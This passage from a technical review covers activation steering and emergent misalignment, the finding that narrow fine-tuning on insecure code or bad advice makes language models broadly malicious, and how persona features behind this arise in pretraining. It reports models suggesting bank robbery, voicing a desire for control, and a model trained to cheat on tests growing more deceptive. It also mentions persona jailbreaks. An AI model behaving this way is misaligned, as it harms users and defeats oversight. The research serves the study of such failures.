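The researcher then generates text from the base model with a·v added at that layer, where a is the steering strength, and compares the output with the chat model's, for instance by KL divergence. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) average over the tokens in each text first and then over texts, so that long texts don't count for more than short ones.

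v compares two models on the same inputs, unlike the usual difference in means, which compares two sets of inputs in one model. This means nobody has to choose a concept in advance, but v includes every average change that post-training made at that layer, even those that don't affect behaviour.

Averaging also removes information about when a change occurs. Suppose post-training adds a vector s at a share q of tokens and changes nothing elsewhere. The average change is then v = q·s. If q is 5 per cent, adding v applies a twentieth of s at every token. Scaling v by a = 20 restores the full s at the right tokens but also applies it to the other 95 per cent. If post-training makes the same change everywhere, q is 1 and v reproduces it. A constant vector is therefore well suited to tone, format and constant tendencies, such as a preference for answering in numbered steps, but it can't determine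 when the model checks a result or declines a request.

The base model may already be able to determine when a behaviour should occur. If it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a constant push towards refusal could move the harmful requests over a threshold and leave the harmless ones below it. So if a constant vector produces well-timed behaviour, the timing must come from the base model.

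There is little direct evidence on steering with average chat-minus-base activation differences. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) computed these differences for Qwen3 1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the middle layer and the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, averaging each token position separately. Adding the resulting vectors to the chat models as they answered ordinary requests did not clearly make the answers more similar to a public chat dataset. But chat models already write like assistants, so their answers had little room to become more chat-like. Web text also lacks the chat template tokens, where base and chat models differ most. A better test would measure the difference at those tokens and add it to the base model.

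### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The same method works well when the fine-tuning has a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues applied it to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a secret word in a guessing game, or, in one case, to express a love of cats. The researchers again averaged the activation differences on unrelated web text. To interpret the averages, they added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, and translated them into words with a technique called Patchscope.

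Steering and Patchscope both revealed the subject of the training data. When steered, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with instructions for a cake. At the most informative token position, 20 to 80 per cent of the words from Patchscope were relevant to the training data, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With only five further queries to the models, the agent identified the broad subject in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the activation differences managed 39 per cent, even with 50 queries. In five false-fact cases, the team also compared the models with the original base model. The first agent did about as well as before, even though the differences now included the much larger change from ordinary post-training.

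Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along v with the base model's:

h′(tuned) = h(tuned) − v̂(v̂·h(tuned)) + v̂(v̂·h(base))

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. This raised the loss on the training documents in all three models tested. On ordinary web text it lowered the loss in two of them, so there the constant cake signal had been doing harm. In the third model, replacing components along other directions was disruptive too, which makes its result hard to interpret. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, often substantially with only one unrelated document for every ten about the false fact. In some cases the model then learned the false fact less well.

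This explains why a constant vector can capture narrow fine-tuning but miss most of chat training. Examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so the model can learn a change that is useful at every token. A chat dataset covers thousands of subjects and calls for different behaviour in each conversation, so an average captures much less of what the model learns. Fine-tuning on medical, food or satellite images, which is narrower than chat training but broader than a single false fact, left only weak traces. Results from narrow fine-tuning are therefore a poor guide to how well the recipe would work between a base model and its chat version.

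Cao and colleagues also derived vectors from narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and averaged the fine-tuned-minus-original differences. In all six models they tested, adding the result to the original model produced harmful answers well outside programming, and more often than in the fine-tuned models. Vectors from secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training data mattered. Cao and colleagues call the original model "base", but it had already been through safety training, so their result doesn't show what a model with pretraining alone would do.

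It shows that a steered model can misbehave more than the fine-tuned model its vector came from. If the vector only restored the fine-tuned model's internal state, one would expect both models to misbehave about equally.

### A backtracking direction that only the reasoning model uses

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they sometimes stop to reconsider. This backtracking comes and goes within a text, so it is a harder case than tone. Ward and colleagues studied it in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. (This kind of training is called distillation.)

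They collected 300 reasoning texts from the distilled model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. Both models then read the same texts, and the researchers computed a difference in means for each:

v = mean(h shortly before backtracking) − mean(h over all the texts)

Vectors taken 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, caused more backtracking than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself. This suggests that they capture something that leads to the behaviour and not just the wording that accompanies it. Both models' vectors worked best around layer 10 of 32.

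The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of 42 degrees. Tsatsos found that safety directions in similar reasoning models had rotated somewhat less, by 30 to 35 degrees. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack about equally well, but neither made the base model backtrack, including the one from the reasoning model.

| Vector from | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
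|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Backtracking |

The base model's activations change along this direction before a passage in which the writer reconsiders, so the base model represents something relevant. But only the reasoning model's later layers turn high values along the direction into backtracking. Fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, which fits the reweighting view.

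Ward and colleagues also ruled out that the vector causes backtracking just by making the word "wait" more likely. They multiplied it by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores and found no substantial increase for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers raised those scores but caused less backtracking. The layer 10 vector probably represents something more abstract, such as doubt about the current approach, though nobody has established what it is.

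There are two reasons for caution. First, the base model was reading text written by the reasoning model, which may contain cues that backtracking is coming. The base model can represent those cues without being able to reach the same state while solving a problem itself. Second, the direction is a poor probe for backtracking because it is active across much of the text. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that the reasoning model combines. They studied only one pair of models, and present the result as proof that such shared representations exist, not as a full account of backtracking.

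### Supplying the timing from the reasoning model

If reasoning depends on doing the right thing at the right moment, one could give a base model several steering vectors and use the reasoning model to determine when to apply each. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built such hybrids from nine pairs of models.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 latents on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It sorted sentences into broad types, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. They then trained one steering vector in the base model for each type. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, training adjusted the vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token.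 A small network learned how strongly to apply the vector each time.

To solve a new problem, both models process the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. Otherwise, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activation to select a type of step, and the base model generates the next token with that type's vector added. The researchers computed the recovered share, which here is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed.

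On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 per cent, the hybrid 95.5 and the reasoning model 97.2, so the hybrid recovered about 94 per cent of the gap. These are the results for all nine pairs on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Recovered, GSM8K | Recovered, MATH500 | Recovered, Hendrycks-MATH | Tokens steered |
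|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12–16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 13–18% |
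| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 13–15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (QwQ) | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

The pairs trained by reinforcement learning recover 76 per cent on average, but the two larger models recover only about 50 to 60 per cent on the harder benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for the others, but the table yields that figure only if QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, counts as distilled. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8 per cent. The Llama pair recovers essentially nothing, which fits Ward and colleagues' failure to make the base model in the same pair backtrack.

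Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The three 32-billion-parameter pairs are the best evidence because they share a base model. The hybrid built from that base model recovers far more when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

The share of steered tokens is less impressive than it sounds, because the hybrid steers only where the models disagree. Copying the reasoning model's token at each of those places would reproduce that model's most likely solution exactly, and might also change only a tenth of the tokens. More importantly, the hybrid doesn't copy tokens. Each time it steers, it receives a strength and a choice among at most 15 vectors, and the choice carries no more than about 4 bits of information.

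Those choices still add up over a long solution, and the reasoning model supplies a lot:

- It runs alongside the base model on every token, and its disagreement triggers the steering.
- Its activation determines which vector to apply.
- Its next tokens were the training target for the vectors and for the network that sets their strength.

In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the vectors steer it. Venhoff and colleagues tested each part in two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, where the full hybrid recovered about 77 per cent of the gap between the base and reasoning models. Choosing vectors at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 per cent. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random tokens recovered 28 per cent in the large model and made the small one perform worse than its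 base model. The base model therefore responds usefully to these particular directions, but most of the gain disappears unless the reasoning model chooses which to use.

Low recovery is less clear evidence of new reasoning steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have failed to find the right vectors for the distilled pairs. Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model less, as Tsatsos found, and a smaller change should be easier to reproduce with a few vectors, whether or not it is a change in timing. All four base models in the successful pairs are from the Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining included mathematics text written by Qwen chat models, so they may already have learned to reason step by step from that text. A pair trained by reinforcement learning from an older base model would help test this.

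### Constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Other experiments generate text without the reasoning model. In bias-only steering, researchers freeze all of a model's weights and use reinforcement learning to train one constant vector per layer. *Label-free steering* (2026) describes adding these vectors to the outputs of the chosen layers. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, one vector per layer would mean 131,072 trained numbers, or about one for every 60,000 weights.

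*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors can match full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) claims only that the vectors account for a large part of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

This is better evidence than the hybrid that the ability is in the base model. The vectors are the same for every problem and every token, so they can't contain information about a particular solution, and anything specific to a problem has to come from the frozen model. The results also complicate the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to reason. Accuracy rises even though a constant vector has no information about timing, so either the base model must already be able to do much of the timing or the benchmarks must not require much of it.

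Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning ability. Sinii and colleagues found that the last layer's vector acts mostly on the first token of the answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector one layer earlier raises the probability of words that describe a procedure and symbols that structure the text. A base model that begins with "Step" is more likely to continue with a worked solution, because worked solutions follow such openings in its training data. The vectors would then be changing the format of the answer, which lets the model use an ability it already had. The experiments covered a narrow range of training settings, and *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* notes that other tasks might need more capacity than constant vectors have.

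Training optimises these vectors to raise the reward, so they need not resemble any state that the base model enters on its own. Ward and colleagues took their vectors from naturally occurring activations, and these did not change the base model's behaviour. Both findings can hold, since a model may respond to an optimised vector but not to one taken from natural activations.

### Changing the state or pushing the output

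Successful steering shows that the base model already had an ability only if the vector puts the model into a state from which it then computes as usual. The vector might instead push the output towards the desired answer by some other route. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents tests that distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers began with a task whose correct computation is known. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the model's activations without changing the written text. They then checked whether the model applied the next move m to the edited state s̃, giving m(s̃), or to the original state s, giving m(s).

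The model arrived at m(s̃) in 80 per cent of cases for one set of moves and 91 per cent for another, against about 2 per cent after the same kind of edit in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. The model was therefore computing from the edited state, since an edit that merely favoured one answer couldn't produce the right answer for each later move.

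They then examined ordinary steering with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding a function vector to the state-tracking model's activations produced the desired next state 64 per cent of the time, not far below the rate for the direct edit. Although the resulting behaviour was similar, the two interventions changed the activations quite differently. The changes had a cosine of only about 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the space that stores the state.

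In the most relevant test for base models, Shih and colleagues had a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate from English to Spanish. Each prompt came in two versions, one with correct examples and one with the same answers shuffled. If steering recreates the state that correct examples produce, it should work both to copy the natural activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one and to add the steering vector at the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. They compared the effects with a reference in which they copied the natural activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

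| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector at full size | 54% | 82% |

In Qwen, the vector worked only when it was 77 times longer than the typical natural difference, and in Llama only when it was 26 times longer. The vector wasn't specific to its task in Qwen, where three other structured directions of the same length had effects of 61 to 67 per cent. In Llama, the other directions had little or no effect.

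Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The natural state may also be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case copying one activation would fail even if the vector eventually led to the same state. Their results therefore show that reproducing a behaviour isn't enough to rule out that steering bypasses a model's own computation, but they don't show that it usually does.

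Experiments on base models could easily include a check on the size of the steering intervention. For a difference in means or an average chat-minus-base vector, a = 1 adds the natural average difference, so a shows how far the intervention departs from it. Ward and colleagues' vector had its effect at moderate strengths but not small ones, which they see as a sign that backtracking depends on several signals together. For the hybrids, one could compare the length of each added vector with the difference between the two models' activations at the same token.

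Correct answers are better evidence of reasoning ability than a change of style, because a vector that only made the text look like reasoning shouldn't make the solutions right. They suggest that the base models in the mathematics experiments already had much of the necessary ability. But accuracy alone doesn't show that a vector meant to make the model check a result has that effect. One could test this by planting an arithmetic error in a half-finished solution and steering the base model at the next sentence. If the vector makes the model check its work, the model should find and correct the error whichever line it is on. If the vector only makes the model sound as if it is checking, the model should write "let me check that" and carry on with the wrong number.

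## Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The examples never mentioned any intention to cause harm, yet the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. Insecure code seems too narrow to teach a model general malice, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what malicious behavior requires. The leading explanation is that base models learn to write as many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that the bad examples make the chat model write as one of them. If so, fine-tuning reweights characters the model had already learned, and researchers should be able to find a representation of the malicious one in the base model.

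### How OpenAI found the toxic persona latent

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect isn't specific to code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

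To see what had changed inside the model, the team at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They then froze it and applied it to the chat model before and after the bad fine-tuning. For each latent j they computed

Δⱼ = mean fⱼ (after fine-tuning) − mean fⱼ (before fine-tuning)

where fⱼ is the latent's strength, averaged over the tokens of 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

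A latent can become more active without affecting the answers, so the team next tested the latents by steering. They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original chat model at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one that left no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. This left ten latents that made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

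The strongest latent, number 10 in the ranking, is called the toxic persona latent. In pretraining text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the mansions they shelled. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

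Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent lowered its loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. This suggests why narrow training has such broad effects. A model that writes as a malicious character predicts wrong advice better, so training on that advice can lower the loss by activating the character, which also brings out the character's other behaviors.

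### Predicting and reversing misalignment

The increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models in the study from the aligned ones, but the team had picked the latent using many of the same models, so the results on mixed datasets are better evidence. The latent became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero for misalignment but was more deceptive on other tests.

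The latent doesn't detect everything scored as misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written answers, whether good or bad, made some models slightly incoherent and raised their misalignment scores, but hardly activated the latent. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect.

They also repeated the fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had post-trained without examples of refusals and then rewarded for answering every request. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on safety training. But the helpful-only models had gone through extensive post-training, so these results provide little evidence about base models.

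Reversing the effect took very little data. After the insecure-code model was trained on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice brought the figure down to 0.5 per cent. So few programming examples seem unlikely to teach a model decent behaviour in general, so the original behaviour was probably still available. However, some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and after the health training the toxic persona latent remained more active than before the bad fine-tuning.

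### What a base model's dictionary can show

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these personas in pretraining, but their method would have led to that conclusion whatever fine-tuning had done. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the base model's SAE, which has no latent for it, would have spread it over the nearest existing latents or left it in the reconstruction error. The latents that changed most would therefore have existed in the base model either way.

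A single latent can control the behaviour in both directions, and the strongest such latent responds to villains in ordinary text. The method didn't guarantee either result. Together they show that a direction that existed before fine-tuning is enough to produce misalignment and has a sensible meaning in the base model. They leave open whether fine-tuning also added something new. One could test this by steering the original model with the part of the activation change that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If that also made the model misaligned, the base dictionary would be missing part of the mechanism.

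Wang and colleagues also steered only post-trained models, so they didn't test whether the base model's later layers respond to the direction. GPT-4o's pretraining data could include jailbreak transcripts from the web. If so, the latent would partly reflect earlier chatbots' output as well as fiction.

Independent evidence has to come from a method that doesn't start with a base model's dictionary. The persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from OLMo-3-7B partly meet this requirement, since the evil vector appeared very early in pretraining and could steer the finished chat model. The remaining step is to connect that vector to emergent misalignment, for instance by ablating it from an OLMo model after fine-tuning on bad advice.

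### Fine-tuning and steering base models

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used full fine-tuning to train the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B on about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice. The base model then gave misaligned answers to 21.25 per cent of unrelated questions, and the chat model to 22.12 per cent. Training on good medical advice left both at 1 per cent or less. The Qwen team's post-training therefore made almost no difference to how far the bad advice generalised.

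Their transplant experiment tests for a shared direction. They fine-tuned the chat model on insecure code, using LoRA, and took the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then added this direction to the base model, which had gone through neither the post-training nor the insecure code. The two models share only their pretraining. In the other direction, they fine-tuned the base model on insecure code and moved its direction into a model trained on secure code. These are the counts from their largest runs:

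| Receiving model | Direction added | Misaligned answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | From the misaligned chat model | 71 |
| Base model | Random | 18 |
| Base model | None | 11 |
| Secure-code model | From the misaligned base model | 67 |
| Secure-code model | Random | 1 |
| Secure-code model | None | 3 |

Over three further training runs, the transplanted direction produced 2.83 per cent misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. A sentiment direction, used as another control, produced 0.38 per cent. The effect is small, but the gap of 71 to 18 is far outside sampling error, and the effect appeared on all eight test questions. Insecure code has only a weak effect on these models in any case. Training the base model on it directly produced 1.84 per cent misaligned answers, so the transplant worked about as well as the fine-tuning.

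Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth run because its source model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, too few to compute a direction, so the average covers only runs in which the fine-tuning had worked. They write in one passage that steering the base model mainly damages coherence and that only instruction-tuned models can express the persona, but their own counts show that the base model expressed it too. In a follow-up test, the base model responded again, while two instruction-tuned models resisted.

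In the base model's activations, the direction also separated misaligned from aligned answers, with an AUROC of about 0.89. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because misaligned and aligned answers use different words, and a classifier that sees only the words might also do well. The control, a probe with shuffled labels, performed at chance, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Drake and Eberstadt claim only that the direction existed before post-training. They don't attribute it to human text, since modern pretraining data can include the output of aligned chat models, as Qwen2.5's does.

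*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* transferred weights instead of a direction. It trained a LoRA adapter for the Qwen3-14B base model on bad medical or risky financial advice, then attached the adapter to the post-trained model. The combined model was emergently misaligned, but only when the adapter was scaled up. The change that the base model learns from bad advice therefore has a similar but weaker effect in the chat model.

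### Is it just the base model coming back?

A rival explanation also involves the base model. Fine-tuning may weaken the effects of post-training, so that the model moves back towards an earlier, unaligned state without adopting a villainous persona. Drake and Eberstadt compared the two explanations by measuring how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved along the average difference between the chat and base models, and along the misalignment direction.

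Fine-tuning on secure code moved the chat models back towards the base model as strongly as fine-tuning on insecure code did, with cosine similarities of about −0.75 to −0.80 to the base-to-chat direction. Only LoRA training on insecure code moved the model towards the misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.11, and that direction was almost perpendicular to the base-to-chat direction. Losing some of the effects of post-training is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment in these models. This makes sense because the original base model gave misaligned answers only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

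Fine-tuning does not always use the misalignment direction, even when the model has it. Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment (0.34 per cent in the chat model) and moved the activations slightly away from the direction. With LoRA, the smallest adapters caused the most misalignment (10.4 per cent at rank 1, compared with 1.3 per cent at rank 64). Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses the persona as a shortcut, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the skill without the persona. They found this pattern only in the 32-billion-parameter model, not in the 7- or 14-billion-parameter versions.

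Pushing a model away from the persona direction during training can make it more misaligned once the push is removed. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, removing the push raised misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 per cent. Pushes in random directions didn't have this effect. Training had apparently compensated for the push by moving the model further towards the persona, which makes it more plausible that the persona helps the model fit the bad advice.

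### Persona vectors and convergent directions

Other researchers look for such directions without an SAE. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which starts from a plain-language description of a trait, automatically generates responses that do and don't show it, and takes the difference in means. Researchers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait or track it to detect when fine-tuning is changing a model's character. Chen and colleagues also added the vector during fine-tuning, which removes the pressure on the model to acquire the trait itself.

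Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to study emergent misalignment. They computed a direction from one misaligned model by taking the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original chat model made it misaligned, and ablating it from other misaligned models, trained on different data, made them less misaligned. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, so they concluded that emergent misalignment converges on a single representation.

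Both groups worked with chat models, so neither result shows that the directions come from pretraining. Convergence would occur if every dataset activated the same pre-existing persona, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites the convergence alongside Moskvoretskii and colleagues' pretraining results. But it could also occur if post-training had built a direction for "unlike the assistant" that all the bad datasets use.

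The convergence is also weaker than it first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds high similarity among models trained on advice or general chat, but low and sometimes negative similarity between those models and models trained on code. In OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, ablating the direction from an insecure-code model increased misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice. After rescaling the activations to stop a few high-variance directions from dominating, Drake and Eberstadt found less overlap even among kinds of advice. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between separate training runs on the same dataset.

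These low cosine similarities don't rule out a shared persona, because quite different vectors can have similar effects. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent active in all their misaligned models, but the other active latents and the kind of misbehaviour varied with the training data. Models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. These results fit a set of related misaligned personas better than a single one.

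A persona vector's name is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues extracted vectors from a chat model and applied them to versions of it that harmful fine-tuning had misaligned. The vectors still worked, so the fine-tuning had not replaced them. But ablating directions such as the "evil" vector raised misalignment above 40 per cent, while amplifying them lowered it below 3 per cent. If the vector simply made the model more evil, the opposite should happen. Perhaps it also carries information that the model uses to recognise and avoid evil, much as the harmfulness direction can make a chat model refuse.

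### Which documents activate the features

If the personas come from pretraining, it should be possible to trace them to particular documents. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied this in four chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model separately on harmful and harmless answers from the same subject area, then compared the SAE latents, which cancels out changes due to the subject alone. Of 126 latents that looked relevant, 25 produced misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Latents picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment.

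The team then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated 23 of these latents. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites, and accounts of domination and abuse. For sarcasm-related latents, the top pages varied in subject and shared only a mocking tone.

A page can activate a latent even if the model didn't learn the latent from that page. If a model learned about villains from novels, a fan site outside its training data would also activate the latent. The developers haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open collection and can't tell whether the models were trained on these pages. They acknowledge that their attribution is correlational. Their finding about what kind of text the latents represent is useful, but it doesn't establish where the latents came from.

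They came closer to a causal test by fine-tuning the models on the pages. If villain stories created the persona, training on more of them might bring it out. Using the lightly cleaned human-written text as the assistant's answers mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 per cent with less than 10 per cent incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random pages produced 4.0 per cent misalignment. The results therefore depended on both the content of the pages and the form in which it was presented.

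Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona the model already has to the assistant's role, rather than teaching it a new one. Villainous answers from the assistant give the model a reason to treat the assistant as a villain, whereas a story about a villain doesn't. The experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that chat models learn more readily from text written by chat models. Wang and colleagues' results also point to this explanation, because fine-tuning on human answers caused less incoherence after GPT-4o had lightly rewritten them.

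### Changing the pretraining data

The direct test is to change a model's pretraining data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. All four became misaligned, including the one pretrained without text about AI and the one pretrained with extra documents about well-behaved AI. No version was consistently more resistant than the others. Stories about evil AI are therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment. Human villains in the pretraining data could still be the source, because the filter did not remove ordinary crime novels or online abuse.

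Removing every human villain from a web-scale dataset is unrealistic, but researchers can control the share of misaligned data in an artificial one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models trained on invented tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned variant. The misaligned share of the pretraining data ranged from 32.5 to 100 per cent. For an easy task, this share made little difference to how broadly misalignment spread after narrow fine-tuning. For a hard task it mattered, apparently because the model needed pretraining to build the representations that misalignment later spread through. The experiment doesn't show what happens in a model that never saw misaligned data, because the lowest share was about a third.

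Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some indirect evidence from ordinary models. They could use a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked with both the pretrained model and the chat model, so pretraining seems to influence where misalignment will show up. But some questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, are more likely to draw bad answers than others, and a predictor may need little more than the question's subject.

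### Misaligned models and role-played villains

If fine-tuning only changes which character the assistant plays, a misaligned model should behave much like the original model when a prompt tells it to play a villain. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it doesn't. They propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart, which they call persona-model collapse. (They refer to the original models as "base", but these are chat models such as GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't involve models with pretraining alone.)

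Each model played 100 characters and, as each one, answered 30 questions about moral values ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Characters also answered less consistently after training. In GPT-4o, a character's repeated answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, in two cases after secure code and never in the original model.

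The models could still follow the instructions. All three versions of GPT-4o gave the right number every time in a simple lookup task with the same answer format. None of the four model families showed a statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test. Much of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning itself. A measure of consistency fell by 75 per cent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, and by 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code.

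An earlier version of the study compares the insecure-code models with the original models role-playing villains. Without any character to play, the insecure-code models gave answers near the top of the scale almost regardless of the question. Costa and Vicente found that the original models answered quite differently when told to play toxic characters, so the insecure-code models were not simply behaving as the originals do when prompted to play a villain.

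This counts against the simplest persona account, in which fine-tuning selects an existing villainous persona and changes nothing else. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the toxic persona latent plays a causal part. Costa and Vicente think that both changes may occur together. The prompted characters may also have been a poor comparison, because several of Wang and colleagues' latents represent sarcasm or satire, and a sarcastic character might fill in a questionnaire carelessly. A closer comparison would be to give the questionnaire to the original GPT-4o while steering it with the toxic persona latent.

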